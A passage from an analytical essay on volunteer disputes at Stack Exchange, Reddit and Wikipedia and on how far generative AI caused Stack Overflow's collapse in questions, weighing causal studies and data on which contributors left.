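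The timing supports this, since moderators were resigning three years before ChatGPT existed. But the interviews took place between August 2024 and April 2025, and people who had joined a strike may prefer to remember a long struggle for principle. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees had spent at least five years as active members, moderators or staff, and the researchers acknowledge that newer and less active members may disagree.

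One interviewee first learned about Cellio by following links from posts about the strike, and then decided to support the strike. For that person, the old grievance became a reason to join a dispute that had begun over AI. Nobody can say how many moderators would have struck over the AI policy alone, because no similar site with a trusted owner imposed a similar policy.

### Reddit's blackouts

Reddit's moderators had won a dispute in July 2015, after the company dismissed Victoria Taylor, who helped them run interviews with public figures. Matias (2016), in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, reports that more than 2,000 subreddits joined the moderators' strike and that the company met their demands. Ellen Pao, then chief executive, apologised for years of broken promises, according to MPR News' *Reddit CEO apologizes days after user revolt over firing of popular figure* (2015). She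 promised better tools, improved search and a staff member to represent moderators' interests, but resigned four days later.

The next large protest, in June 2023, concerned Reddit's plan to charge outside apps for access to its posts. Many moderators used such apps because they found the tools better than Reddit's own. Apollo, a popular app for the iPhone, made about 7 billion requests a month. At $12,000 for every 50 million requests, it would have owed

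(7,000 ÷ 50) × $12,000 × 12 ≈ $20 million a year,

which its developer could not pay.

On 12 June more than 8,000 subreddits, including some of the site's largest, closed to the public or stopped accepting posts. Most planned to reopen after 48 hours. Steve Huffman told staff that the protest would pass and had not significantly affected revenue. When some subreddits stayed closed, Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them. A few communities reopened but labelled themselves as adult, which kept ads off their pages, and Reddit removed several of the moderators responsible.

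Reddit exempted non-commercial apps for people with disabilities from its charges and kept moderators' own bots and tools free, but it had announced most of these exemptions before the blackout. The charges began on 1 July, and Apollo and several other apps closed.

The 48-hour limit made it easy for Reddit to wait out the blackout. Its 2023 revenue was $804 million, or about $2.2 million a day, so losing all of it for two days would have cost $4.4 million, less than a quarter of Apollo's bill for one year. Stack Exchange's moderators had set no end date, so the company could not work out what waiting would cost.

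### Deleted answers and paused summaries

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that it would give OpenAI access to members' posts under a commercial deal. Some members deleted their answers or replaced them with protests and gibberish. Others changed their usernames to say they no longer fed AI. Moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the people responsible. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in these restorations around the announcement, though they don't estimate how many people took part in the protest.

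The announcement received 1,065 more votes against than for. Scholtz and colleagues also read 81 posts in which members with more than 1,000 reputation points responded to four of the company's AI announcements. The reactions were 98% negative where these members discussed credit for their work and 99% negative where they discussed payment. These percentages cover experienced members who cared enough to write, and are little evidence of what the millions who only read think.

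Deleting answers was a poor form of protest, because contributors couldn't withdraw the licence and the company kept earlier versions. It mainly hurt readers who needed an answer before a moderator restored it. An owner can easily restore deleted answers but can't make anyone write new ones.

Wikipedia's editors had more success in June 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation planned a two-week trial in which some mobile readers could open an AI-written summary, labelled as unverified, at the top of an article. It wanted to help people who found articles too technical. Editors objected that articles already open with a human-written summary, and that readers would blame Wikipedia for any errors despite the label. The Foundation paused the trial that month and said it would not introduce summaries without involving editors.

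The concession cost little money, since no contract or large source of income depended on the trial. The decision also shows why voice can be a poor guide to what people want. Readers who struggle with technical articles seldom visit the pages where editors discuss policy, so the people the summaries were meant to help had almost no part in the decision to stop them.

### What gives volunteers bargaining power

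Owners usually give in when they stand to lose less by conceding than by continuing the dispute. How much they stood to lose by conceding varied a good deal between these cases.

| Dispute | What volunteers did | What conceding would cost the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, 2023 | Stopped moderating, with no end date | Some control over policy; possible unfair suspensions | Most demands met |
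| Reddit, 2023 | Closed subreddits, mostly for two days | Income and control over access to posts | Minor exemptions |
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | Deleted or defaced answers | A commercial deal with OpenAI | No change to the deal |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | Objected in public | One trial of a new feature | Trial paused |

How much a company risks by resisting its volunteers depends partly on whether they can leave. Wu and colleagues argue that companies listen more when members can credibly leave, meaning that they have a working alternative and their data is not locked into the old site. Stack Exchange's members, unlike Reddit's, could copy the archive, and after the dispute over the data dump they spread copies through file-sharing networks.

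The right to copy a site's content is of limited use without enough people to do the work. Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that former Stack Exchange members began building after Cellio's dismissal, decided against a large-scale import because it had too few volunteers. Its developers live in different time zones and work on it around their jobs. One interviewee told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

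Suppose a site has 100 answerers, each of whom can answer a random 3% of questions. The chance that at least one of them can answer a given question is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If 30 of 100 contributors move to a new site, a question there has only a 60% chance of being answered, compared with 88% on the old site. People with questions therefore have a reason to stay, even if they agree with everything the leavers said about the owner. Search engines also keep sending readers to the old site's established pages, as they did after editors left Fandom, so people who answer on the new site have a much smaller audience.

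MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, is in an unusually strong position. It runs on the Stack Exchange network, but the company doesn't own it. *Whither Stack Overflow Archives?* (2023) quotes one of its moderators, David Roberts, on the "ever-present option of moving to a new home". Its members share a profession and often know one another, which should make it easier to organise a move together.

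Volunteers also have more power if the owner can't easily replace them. Reddit can appoint a new moderator in an afternoon, which may be good enough for a forum of funny pictures, but it would have more trouble finding people able to judge a long answer on r/AskHistorians. Stack Exchange's members normally elect their moderators, so if the company had dismissed the strikers, it would have had to ask the same angry community to choose their successors. The strikers also ran some of the network's most useful anti-spam software, which the company could not take over by removing their moderator powers.

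### Should volunteers have a veto?

Wu and colleagues suggest giving a seat on the owner's board to a community representative who could veto site-wide changes to moderation policy. If Stack Exchange had had such a veto in place in May 2023, it would have had to persuade moderators before announcing its AI policy.

The agreement of August 2023 is much weaker. The company must give moderators time to comment, but it may then ignore them. The negotiators also outlined a way for moderators to rule that the company had broken the agreement. Provisionally, at least 20% of moderators would have to vote, and 90% of those voting would have to find a violation. With 541 moderators, that meant about 108 voters and about 97 votes for a violation. The 125 moderators who signed the strike letter would have been enough, but the 50 who voted on ending the strike would not. If moderators found a violation,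 the company would have to reverse its action and apologise publicly.

Owners have a serious argument against giving volunteers a veto. The company has to answer in court if it mishandles personal data or leaves illegal material online, and it has to pay its staff even if income falls. Volunteers face neither risk. In the 2023 dispute, the company suspected that moderators were suspending people unfairly because of how they wrote English. If the company had been right, a veto would have let moderators block a correction to their own mistakes.

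It is also unclear whom a representative would represent. Moderators and long-standing members would probably choose one of their own, since newcomers and readers rarely take part in policy debates. That representative could then use a veto to protect the archive's strict standards, even where they disadvantage newcomers.

Volunteers bear a risk too, because a bad decision can ruin something they spent years building. But that doesn't mean they need a say over everything. A narrower veto could cover slower decisions, such as a new licence, the end of the data dumps or the evidence needed to suspend someone, and exclude legal duties and emergencies. The owner could override the veto after a fixed delay if it published its reasons. A month's delay would have harmed Stack Exchange less than a nine-week strike, though it would also have left any unfair suspensions in place for another month.

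The Wikimedia Foundation offers a partial precedent. In June 2019 it banned Fram, an administrator on English Wikipedia, for a year after complaints that it kept confidential. About twenty administrators resigned. The Foundation then let the site's elected Arbitration Committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban but did not restore Fram's administrator powers. An elected body can evidently overrule an owner without approving of everything the volunteer did. Board seats seem less useful for everyday disputes. The community and affiliated groups select the candidates for up to half of the Foundation's board seats, yet editors still had to protest on a discussion page to stop the AI summaries.

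A commercial owner also has reason to refuse a veto because a buyer would probably pay less for a site whose rules it couldn't freely change. Members can prepare for a dispute without the owner's consent. Wu and colleagues recommend making regular backups and setting up a meeting place outside the platform while relations are still good. For sites like Reddit, they suggest that people could donate copies of their own posts.

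## How much of the fall in participation did generative AI cause?

Generative AI can't have caused all of the fall in participation on Stack Overflow, because questions had been falling for more than eight years when ChatGPT appeared. Most people who stopped posting never joined a strike or read a policy announcement, and the obvious explanation for their departure is that a chatbot now answers their questions.

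### Counting the questions

Cornelißen counted new questions on Stack Overflow using Stack Exchange's Data Explorer, which lets anyone search a public copy of its posts.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT came out on the 30th) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
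| September 2026 | 969 |
| October 2026, up to the 24th | 808 |

At the pace of its first 24 days, October would have ended with about 1,040 questions. The count may have settled at around 1,000 a month, though three months are too few to be sure.

Published figures for the same month often disagree, partly because the database leaves out deleted questions and people keep deleting them long after the month ends. PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions for July in early August, but by late October Cornelißen found only 1,175. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline since 2014 is probably steeper than the table suggests. But some figures rose. The count for June went from 1,076 in August to 1,705 in October, which deletion can't explain. Moderators may have restored some deleted questions, or the public copy of the database may have been incomplete in August. Neither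 publication explains the difference.

Partial months cause larger errors. For January 2026, PPC Land gives 2,910 questions and ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) gives 2,640, but Uzwyshyn's *The Great Knowledge Worker Paradigm Shift* (2026) gives 321. At the daily rate implied by the other two counts, 321 questions is three or four days' worth, so Uzwyshyn probably ran the query in the first few days of January.

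These discrepancies make it hard to say whether July was busier than June. They hardly matter next to the 109,120 questions of November 2022.

### Extending the old trend

Between March 2014 and November 2022, a period of 8.67 years, the monthly count changed each year by an average factor of

(109,120 ÷ 207,169)^(1 ÷ 8.67) ≈ 0.929,

which is a decline of about 7% a year. If that decline had continued for the 3.83 years to September 2026, the site would have received

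109,120 × 0.929^3.83 ≈ 82,000 questions

that month. It received 969. It is tempting to call the missing 81,000 the effect of AI, but the calculation can't show that.

The result depends on where the trend starts. PPC Land reports 182,854 questions for April 2020, when programmers working from home during lockdown were asking strangers instead of colleagues. Questions then fell about 18% a year until November 2022, and at that rate there would be about 51,000 in September 2026. Starting in April 2020 exaggerates the downward trend because the lockdown surge was temporary, but starting at the all-time peak isn't neutral either.

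The old trend might have steepened even without AI, since a network effect can work in reverse and turn a slow decline into a collapse. The gap also includes the effects of anything else that changed after November 2022.

September's count is less than 2% of what either trend predicts, so the recent fall would look ordinary only against a very unusual baseline. But in absolute terms, nearly half of the fall since 2014 (98,000 of 206,000 questions a month) happened before ChatGPT came out.

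### Forums that ChatGPT could hardly reach

A better baseline would be a similar site that ChatGPT didn't affect. No such site exists, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses four that ChatGPT should have affected less. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, qualify because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow qualify because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time.

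They used difference-in-differences, counting questions and answers each week for 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after. Their model is

log(posts) = site + week + *β* × treated.

The "site" term accounts for lasting differences in size between sites. The "week" term accounts for anything that affects all five sites together, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow after the release and zero otherwise, so *β* measures how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites after that.

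In round numbers, posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months. If posts on the comparison sites fell by 11% over the same period, Stack Overflow's would have been expected to fall by 11% too without ChatGPT, to 53,400 a week. The actual figure of 40,000 is 25% lower than that, which is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

The published estimate is a fall of 25% after six months. The average over the whole period is lower, at 15%, because people took time to adopt the new tool. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated an average fall of 16% in posts and 12% in questions alone, though the estimate for questions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

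### What would break the comparison

The method assumes that without ChatGPT the five sites would have kept moving in parallel. Nobody can check this for the months after the release, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked the months before it by estimating a separate gap for each week. They also tried allowing each site its own long-term trend. The result held up. That is reassuring, though sites that moved together for a year could still have diverged for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT.

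The moderators' ban on AI-written answers could also distort the estimate, because it affected only Stack Overflow and began at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng, who conclude that the loss of answers after such bans partly caused the loss of questions. The ban may therefore have caused some of the 25%. But the moderators imposed it because of ChatGPT, so an estimate of generative AI's direct and indirect effects on the site should probably include it.

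That winter's layoffs at large American technology companies probably affected the English-language site more than the Russian or Chinese one, and they had little to do with AI.

The 25% estimate may be too low, because ChatGPT could also have reduced posting on the comparison sites. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached it through virtual private networks, and some mathematicians presumably tried it. Any such reduction would narrow the gap between those sites and Stack Overflow, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. That holds only if nothing else, such as the layoffs, widened the gap.

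The pattern within Stack Overflow also suggests that AI contributed to the fall. Posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, which had the most public code for models to learn from. In the earlier version, posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, may have risen slightly, perhaps because more people were building AI systems.

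### Stack Overflow against Reddit

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) looked at visits as well as posts. For visits, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other websites whose combined traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's until ChatGPT's release. By March 2023, Stack Overflow was getting about a million fewer visitors a day than the synthetic control predicted, a loss of roughly 12%.

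Pang and colleagues estimated that questions fell by just over 10%, based on the site's 50 most common topics in the winter of ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. On its own, this comparison is weaker than the one with Russian and Chinese sites, because it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else new that winter, including the layoffs.

But Burtch and colleagues repeated the analysis on Reddit's forums for the same programming topics and found no detectable fall. If layoffs, less coding or a loss of interest in a language such as Python had caused the fall on Stack Overflow, participation in the matching Reddit forums should have fallen too.

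Burtch and colleagues credit Reddit's "social fabric", meaning that people go there partly for each other's company. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Reddit's forums also differ in accepting vague questions and in carrying news, jokes and project showcases, so the total number of posts could stay level even if technical questions disappeared. The data also stop in mid-March 2023, before most programmers used AI routinely.

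### After the first six months

Both studies end before summer 2023. Monthly questions have fallen by about 98% since then, and nobody has a good controlled estimate of how much of that fall AI caused. The sites used for comparison have become less useful as controls, because chatbots are now good at mathematics and programmers in Russia and China have plenty of other models to choose from.

Kim and colleagues follow Stack Overflow for a full year after the release using an interrupted time series. It needs no comparison site. In simplified form, the model is

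*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × time + *β*₂ × post + *β*₃ × time since release.

*β*₁ is the trend before the release, *β*₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and *β*₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Kim and colleagues found that regular askers posted fewer questions and regular answerers posted fewer answers. The method can't separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other events, and their year of data includes both the ban and the strike. They also chose regulars who had been active in the twelve months ending on the day of the release. Some of them would have become less active anyway, because people chosen for a busy year tend to be less active afterwards.

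Another approach is to compare sites by how well AI can answer their questions. Du, Li and colleagues did this for seven Stack Exchange communities in a preprint of August 2026, which SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) summarises. In the communities whose questions AI answered best, the share of newcomers still active a year later fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while there was little change among committed regulars. A general decline of forums would not obviously be linked to how well AI answers a site's questions.

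The best evidence on the later years may be a rough comparison of Stack Overflow's yearly question totals with the share of developers in its annual survey who used AI tools. PPC Land gives the question totals, and Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the survey figures.

| Year | New questions | As a share of 2022 | Developers not using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 100% | no figure |
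| 2023 | 788,512 | 59% | 56% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 30% | 38% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 8% | 21% |

If everyone who took up AI had stopped asking questions and everyone else had carried on as in 2022, the two right-hand columns would match. They nearly do in 2023, but by 2025 the site had well under half the questions expected from people who hadn't taken up AI. Allowing for the earlier 7% decline lowers the expected figure to about 17%, which is still twice the actual one.

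So by 2025 people who didn't use AI were probably asking fewer questions too. Perhaps the site had become worse for them, with fewer experts to reply. If ChatGPT started that decline, it also caused the later losses, even among people who have never used a chatbot. Alternatively, students and other frequent askers may have taken up AI sooner than the average survey respondent, in which case the last column overstates how many askers weren't using it.

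### The other suspects

If something other than generative AI caused the fall, it must also account for the faster decline after ChatGPT's release. Questions fell by an average of 7% a year before the release, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

Former members seem to favor strict moderation as the explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) notes that the decline began around 2014, when the company made moderators more efficient and they started closing more questions, faster. Its author stopped asking questions at about that time because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Such treatment must have driven away many contributors, but it was just as common in 2019, when people still asked 1.76 million questions.

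Moderation may have mattered more by making people readier to leave once they had an alternative. Suppose 100 people have a programming question. A harsh reception alone would drive away 10 of them, and a chatbot alone would attract 40. Together they would draw away 70, because many people put up with rudeness only when they have nowhere else to ask. AI accounts for 40 of those losses if we count it first, but 60 if we count the harsh reception first, which is one reason to distrust any exact percentage.

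A saturated archive would also reduce the number of new questions. Stack Overflow already holds about 24 million, and someone with a common problem usually finds that it was asked about years ago. Saturation fits the slow decline after 2014 well. It also weakens one argument that AI caused the fall. Python and JavaScript have the fullest archives as well as the most training data, so questions about them should fall most under either explanation. But an archive fills up gradually, and new software keeps creating new problems, so saturation can't explain why the number of questions halved in a single year.

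Some questions probably moved to Discord, Telegram and video before others moved to AI. *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the move to programming groups on Discord and Telegram to around 2020 and describes them as much more relaxed places to ask. That timing fits the faster decline after the first lockdowns, although some of that decline was just the end of the lockdown surge. Nobody has counted the questions in these mostly private groups. For them to explain the later collapse, hundreds of thousands of people would have had to start using them at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

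The 2023 strike is easier to dismiss as a main cause. It began on 5 June, after data collection for both early causal studies had ended, and strikers withheld moderation rather than questions. It may have driven away some experienced answerers over the longer term, but the steepest percentage fall came two years later.

Coding assistants inside the editor are also generative AI, so they are an alternative explanation to ChatGPT but not to generative AI as a whole. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022, so AI may already have affected the last months of the "before" period in these studies. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, slightly more than the 63% who used chatbots. An agent can run a script, detect a decoding error and fix it by itself, so the programmer may never learn that the file used an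 old encoding and may have nothing to ask a person or a chatbot. The spread of these agents probably helps explain why 2025 was so much worse than 2023.

Generative AI very probably caused most of the fall in participation since late 2022, partly by answering people's questions and partly because the initial decline led to further decline. It had almost nothing to do with the earlier fall.

### Why factual questions go first

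ChatGPT was often wrong in 2022, yet programmers started leaving within weeks. This makes more sense once one considers how cheap it is to test a fix. Suppose a chatbot's answer takes three minutes to get and try, and a good answer on Stack Overflow takes an hour to arrive. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, trying it first and posting only if it fails takes on average

3 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes.

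That is less than 60 whenever *p* is greater than 5%. So a chatbot that is wrong nine times out of ten is still worth trying first, as long as the user can tell when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues make a related point about programming, where people can generally test whether an answer works.

Someone who asks which dishwasher will last ten years, or a patient who asks how a knee feels a month after surgery, can't quickly test the answer. They rely on the answerer having owned the dishwasher or had the operation. A chatbot has done neither, though it can repeat what owners and patients have written. People who ask for opinions often want to know what a certain group thinks, so it matters who answers. A correct answer alone doesn't satisfy someone who wants company, although some people do talk to chatbots for company.

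The difference shows up even within programming. Burtch and colleagues found the largest falls in self-contained topics such as Python, SQL and pandas, a Python library for tables of data. Topics such as Docker and Amazon's cloud services held up better, because answers there often depend on how a particular company has set up its systems. Coding agents can now read much of that set-up themselves, so the protection has presumably weakened, but it hasn't vanished. In the 2026 survey, 61% of developers working with AI used it for debugging but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

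Some evidence from Reddit doesn't fit the theory. Kim and colleagues cite research in which newcomers posted more after ChatGPT's release in subreddits about objective or factual subjects, where substitution should be strongest. Experts became less active in some subreddits with many loyal members, where social ties should have kept them. One explanation is that AI also makes posts easier to write. If so, people may be writing less themselves even where the number of posts is steady, and the early comparison between Stack Overflow and Reddit probably understates the risk to Reddit.

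Wikipedia doesn't rely on people asking questions, but Kim and colleagues cite similar evidence that views and edits there fell more for articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers.

### "Reports of our death"

Stack Overflow replied on 29 October 2026, a day after the September figure drew some 700 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The company's head of community wrote, in a post quoted by Slashdot, that predictions of the site's demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The head of community argued that developers still use the site's answers through AI tools, and that they visit the site to check the tools' output and to ask more advanced questions.

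Stack Overflow is right that a count of questions doesn't measure reading. In its 2025 survey, 68% of respondents said they had never taken part in questions and answers on the site or did so less than once a year (Stack Overflow, 2025). Those people could read the site every day without showing up in the monthly count of questions.

But the post gives no figures for visits, which the company has published before. When a chart of collapsing traffic circulated in 2023, Stack Overflow (2023) replied that its traffic was only about 5% lower than in 2022. It acknowledged a fall of about 14% in April, which it attributed to developers trying GPT-4. A long-standing member commented that questions and answers had dropped by more than 70% since May 2020, and that the company was measuring the wrong thing. Reading had evidently held up much better than writing, but the 2026 post doesn't show whether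 it still does.

The company's survey suggests that visits to check AI answers don't make up for the lost visits for simple questions. Four times as many respondents said they visited less for simple questions as said they visited more to check AI answers, and the second group was smaller than a year earlier. These figures are shares of respondents and don't measure the number of visits. Someone who used to look up three errors a day and now checks one AI answer a month could truthfully give both replies.

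The claim about advanced questions doesn't describe the site accurately. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), about 13% of questions were advanced before generative AI arrived, which would mean roughly 14,400 advanced questions in November 2022. Even if all 969 questions asked in September were advanced, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by 93%. Developers may well be asking harder questions than they used to, but they must be asking most of them elsewhere.

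People do, in a sense, use Stack Overflow whenever they use a model trained on it, but outsiders can't measure this use, and it depends on a stock of answers that is barely growing. If the company has figures showing that people still read the site in large numbers, it could easily answer its critics by publishing them.

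## Who leaves, who stays, and what happens to quality?

Stack Overflow still gets about a thousand questions a month and needs people who can answer them. In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI was driving those people away. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) said the most skilled members were leaving disproportionately. Du and colleagues' study of seven other Stack Exchange sites, which came out a month later, suggests almost the opposite, because committed regulars mostly stayed and newcomers disappeared.

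The July stories came from *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, which InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) summarises. The table sets it beside Du and colleagues' preprint, *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, the study by Kim and colleagues and a working paper by Simin Li and Neha Sharma, reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*

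| Study | Sample | Period | Who counts as an expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 926,739 Stack Overflow members | November 2021 to November 2023 | Members with at least 10 posts in the year before ChatGPT, at least 80% of them answers | Experts wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them |
| Ching | 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors | 17 months | Members with high reputation | Experts' departures sped up; other members tended to leave first |
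| Du and colleagues | Seven smaller Stack Exchange sites | 2016 to 2025 | Members with ten or more recorded interactions | Little change among experts; newcomer retention nearly halved on the two sites AI answers best |
| Li and Sharma | 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions | 2018 to 2023 | None, since they classify questions | Questions on existing topics fell 13.4%; questions combining topics in new ways rose 3.9% |

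### Do experts leave?

Ching's results are milder than the headlines. Less established contributors tended to leave first, and high-reputation members then left at an accelerating rate, gradually closing the gap between the two groups. Suppose 10% of ordinary members leave every month, while the monthly rate among experts rises from 2% to 6%. The experts' rate has tripled, but an expert is still more likely to stay than an ordinary member. The News International also concluded that AI, not strict moderation, had hurt the site's best contributors, but departure rates alone can't separate the effects of AI from those of moderation.

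Other evidence also indicates that established members are the most likely to stay. *Stranded Credentials* (2026), which examines a reputation system based on medals, found that 7.8% of members without a medal kept participating into the AI era, compared with 56.6% of those with six or more. The medals themselves may have little effect on whether members stay, because people who win six were already very active.

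The studies appear to conflict partly because they measure leaving differently. Suppose an expert wrote 100 answers in 2022 and five in 2024. Du and colleagues measure retention, so they would count this person as having stayed, while Kim and colleagues count answers, so they would record a 95% drop in the person's contribution.

The definitions of an expert also cover different people. Reputation points don't expire, so a member who earned 30,000 before 2015 and now visits twice a year still has a high reputation. Kim and colleagues would put that member among the low-activity users, and would count someone who joined last year and wrote 50 answers as an expert. Ching's high-reputation group may therefore include more veterans who were already becoming less active.

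Reputation is also hard to study because the public copies of Stack Exchange's data give each member's score on the day of the copy, so people who stayed longer have had more time to collect points. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), which covers ten years of a Stack Exchange site for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain, warns about this problem. Kim and colleagues avoided reputation scores because of it. A study that relied on final scores would make experts look more likely to stay than they were, so it would tend to hide an exodus of experts.

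The studies also cover different sites. Ching studied Stack Overflow, as did Kim and colleagues, and AI can answer nearly everything asked there. Only two of the seven sites that Du and colleagues studied, Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, deal mainly with code. On those two, the share of regulars still active a year later fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, which is not a statistically significant change. But small sites have few regulars, so a modest real decline could easily go undetected.

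The results are compatible if experts were slower to leave than everyone else, wrote less while they stayed, and became more willing to leave over time. This seems to me the most likely interpretation, though no study has tracked all three in the same experts.

Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression". AI lets a beginner post something that looks like an expert's answer, so experts get less recognition for their effort. In the university's statement, reposted as The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, Ching says experts are leaving because their expertise no longer stands out, not because they can't compete with the technology.

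A shortage of questions could also explain these departures. Kim and colleagues estimate that by the end of the first year after ChatGPT's release, habitual answerers were posting roughly a quarter fewer answers per person in an active week than their earlier trend implied. New questions on the site fell by 41% in 2023, so people who enjoy answering had less to answer, whether or not anyone still recognised their skill. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare topics that lost similar shares of their questions but differ in how convincingly AI answers them. If signal compression is driving experts away, more of them should leave the topics where AI answers are more convincing.

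### Did askers become answerers?

Kim and colleagues sorted members by how they had posted in the year before ChatGPT. Habitual askers, whom the paper calls consumers, posted at least ten times, and at least 80% of their posts were questions. There were 11,324 habitual askers, 20,650 habitual answerers and 11,383 members who regularly did both. Everyone else posted too little to classify.

Immediately after the release, habitual askers went from posting an average of about 1.1 answers a week to nearly 1.3. Kim and colleagues read this as a shift from asking to answering. They suggest that some people had always wanted to give something back but lacked the knowledge or confidence, in which case AI helped these free riders become contributors.

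The average is misleading, however. It appears to leave out people who posted no answers in a given week, since even members with fewer than ten posts in a year average more than one answer a week. A better guide is how many habitual askers answered anything each year and how much they wrote.

| Habitual askers | Number of people | Answers each, year before | Answers each, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
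| Answered in both years | 2,802 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Answered only before | 4,506 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Answered only after | 611 | 0 | 2.36 |
| Never answered | 3,405 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying these figures gives about 16,000 answers in the year before ChatGPT and 9,100 in the year after, a fall of 43%, though some decline is normal after an unusually busy year. The average per answerer rose because thousands of people who had rarely answered stopped altogether. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this change in who was answering, but it accounts for most of the shift they describe. Some of the 611 new answerers may well have needed AI to get started, but together they replaced only about a fifth of what the 4,506 had written.

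Before the release, askers accepted about 34% of answers from habitual askers and 40% of answers from habitual answerers. The rate for habitual askers then dropped by 2 percentage points and kept falling, while the rate for habitual answerers rose by about 2.3 points. Kim and colleagues checked whether habitual askers had moved to harder questions, to questions whose askers never accept anything, or to questions that already had more answers, but none of these explained the drop. The researchers suggest that habitual askers' answers contained more mistakes or that askers had come to prefer established members.

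AI-written mistakes are a plausible cause. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how closely members' answers resembled its output. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the score for habitual askers' answers rose from 0.56 to 0.58 when ChatGPT was released, while the score for habitual answerers stayed at about 0.62. Habitual answerers had the higher score even before the release, so high similarity may partly mean that an answer is clear and conventional. The rise among habitual askers is consistent with some of them pasting in AI text, but it is small and the measure is crude.

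Among low-activity members, who make up 95% of the sample, the accepted share rose by about 5 points, more than it did for the experts. That doesn't fit the explanation that novices were posting bad AI answers. The problem with answers from habitual askers, who are 1.2% of the sample, didn't extend to inexperienced contributors in general.

### Where new experts come from

The pipeline argument is that beginners who take their basic questions to a chatbot may never become the experts who answer other people's. An expert on Stack Overflow may have started years ago by asking about a Python loop, come back with a harder question after a stranger answered the first, and later answered somebody else's basic question. Without beginners following this path, the site would keep its current experts for a while and then fail to replace them.

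Du and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for it. On the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell from 11.5% to 6.0%. On Statistics, Physics and Chemistry it fell from 12.7% to 9.7%, and on Cooking and Travel from 6.9% to 5.1%. Du and colleagues describe a gradient, with larger losses where AI can more easily produce the knowledge and users can more easily check it. That gradient holds in percentage points, but in relative terms retention fell by 48% on the code-heavy sites, 24% on the science sites and 26% on the cooking and travel sites. The main difference is therefore between the code-heavy sites and the other two groups.

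The Artificial Intelligence site may also have been a special case. ChatGPT suddenly drew public attention to the site's subject, and visitors with only one question about chatbots would lower the retention rate even if serious newcomers behaved as before.

A fall in newcomer retention can shrink a community without any regular changing their behaviour. If *n* newcomers arrive each year, a share *s* become regulars, and a share *k* of existing regulars stay from one year to the next, the number of regulars settles at

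*n* × *s* ÷ (1 − *k*).

Suppose a site gains 3,700 newcomers a year and, as a simplification, everyone still active after a year counts as a regular. At the earlier retention rates of 11.5% for newcomers and 57.7% for regulars, the site has about 1,000 regulars. If newcomer retention drops to 6.0% and nothing else changes, that number falls to about 800 after one year, 685 after two, and eventually 525. An owner who tracked only the retention of regulars would miss the decline, because that rate stays at 57.7%.

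The real sites shrank faster because fewer newcomers arrived too. The connected core of the Data Science site, the group of users linked by answering one another, fell from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024. Part of that fall must predate ChatGPT. Du and colleagues also found that the remaining conversations on the code-heavy sites split into more separate clusters, so a newcomer is less likely to meet people from other parts of the community.

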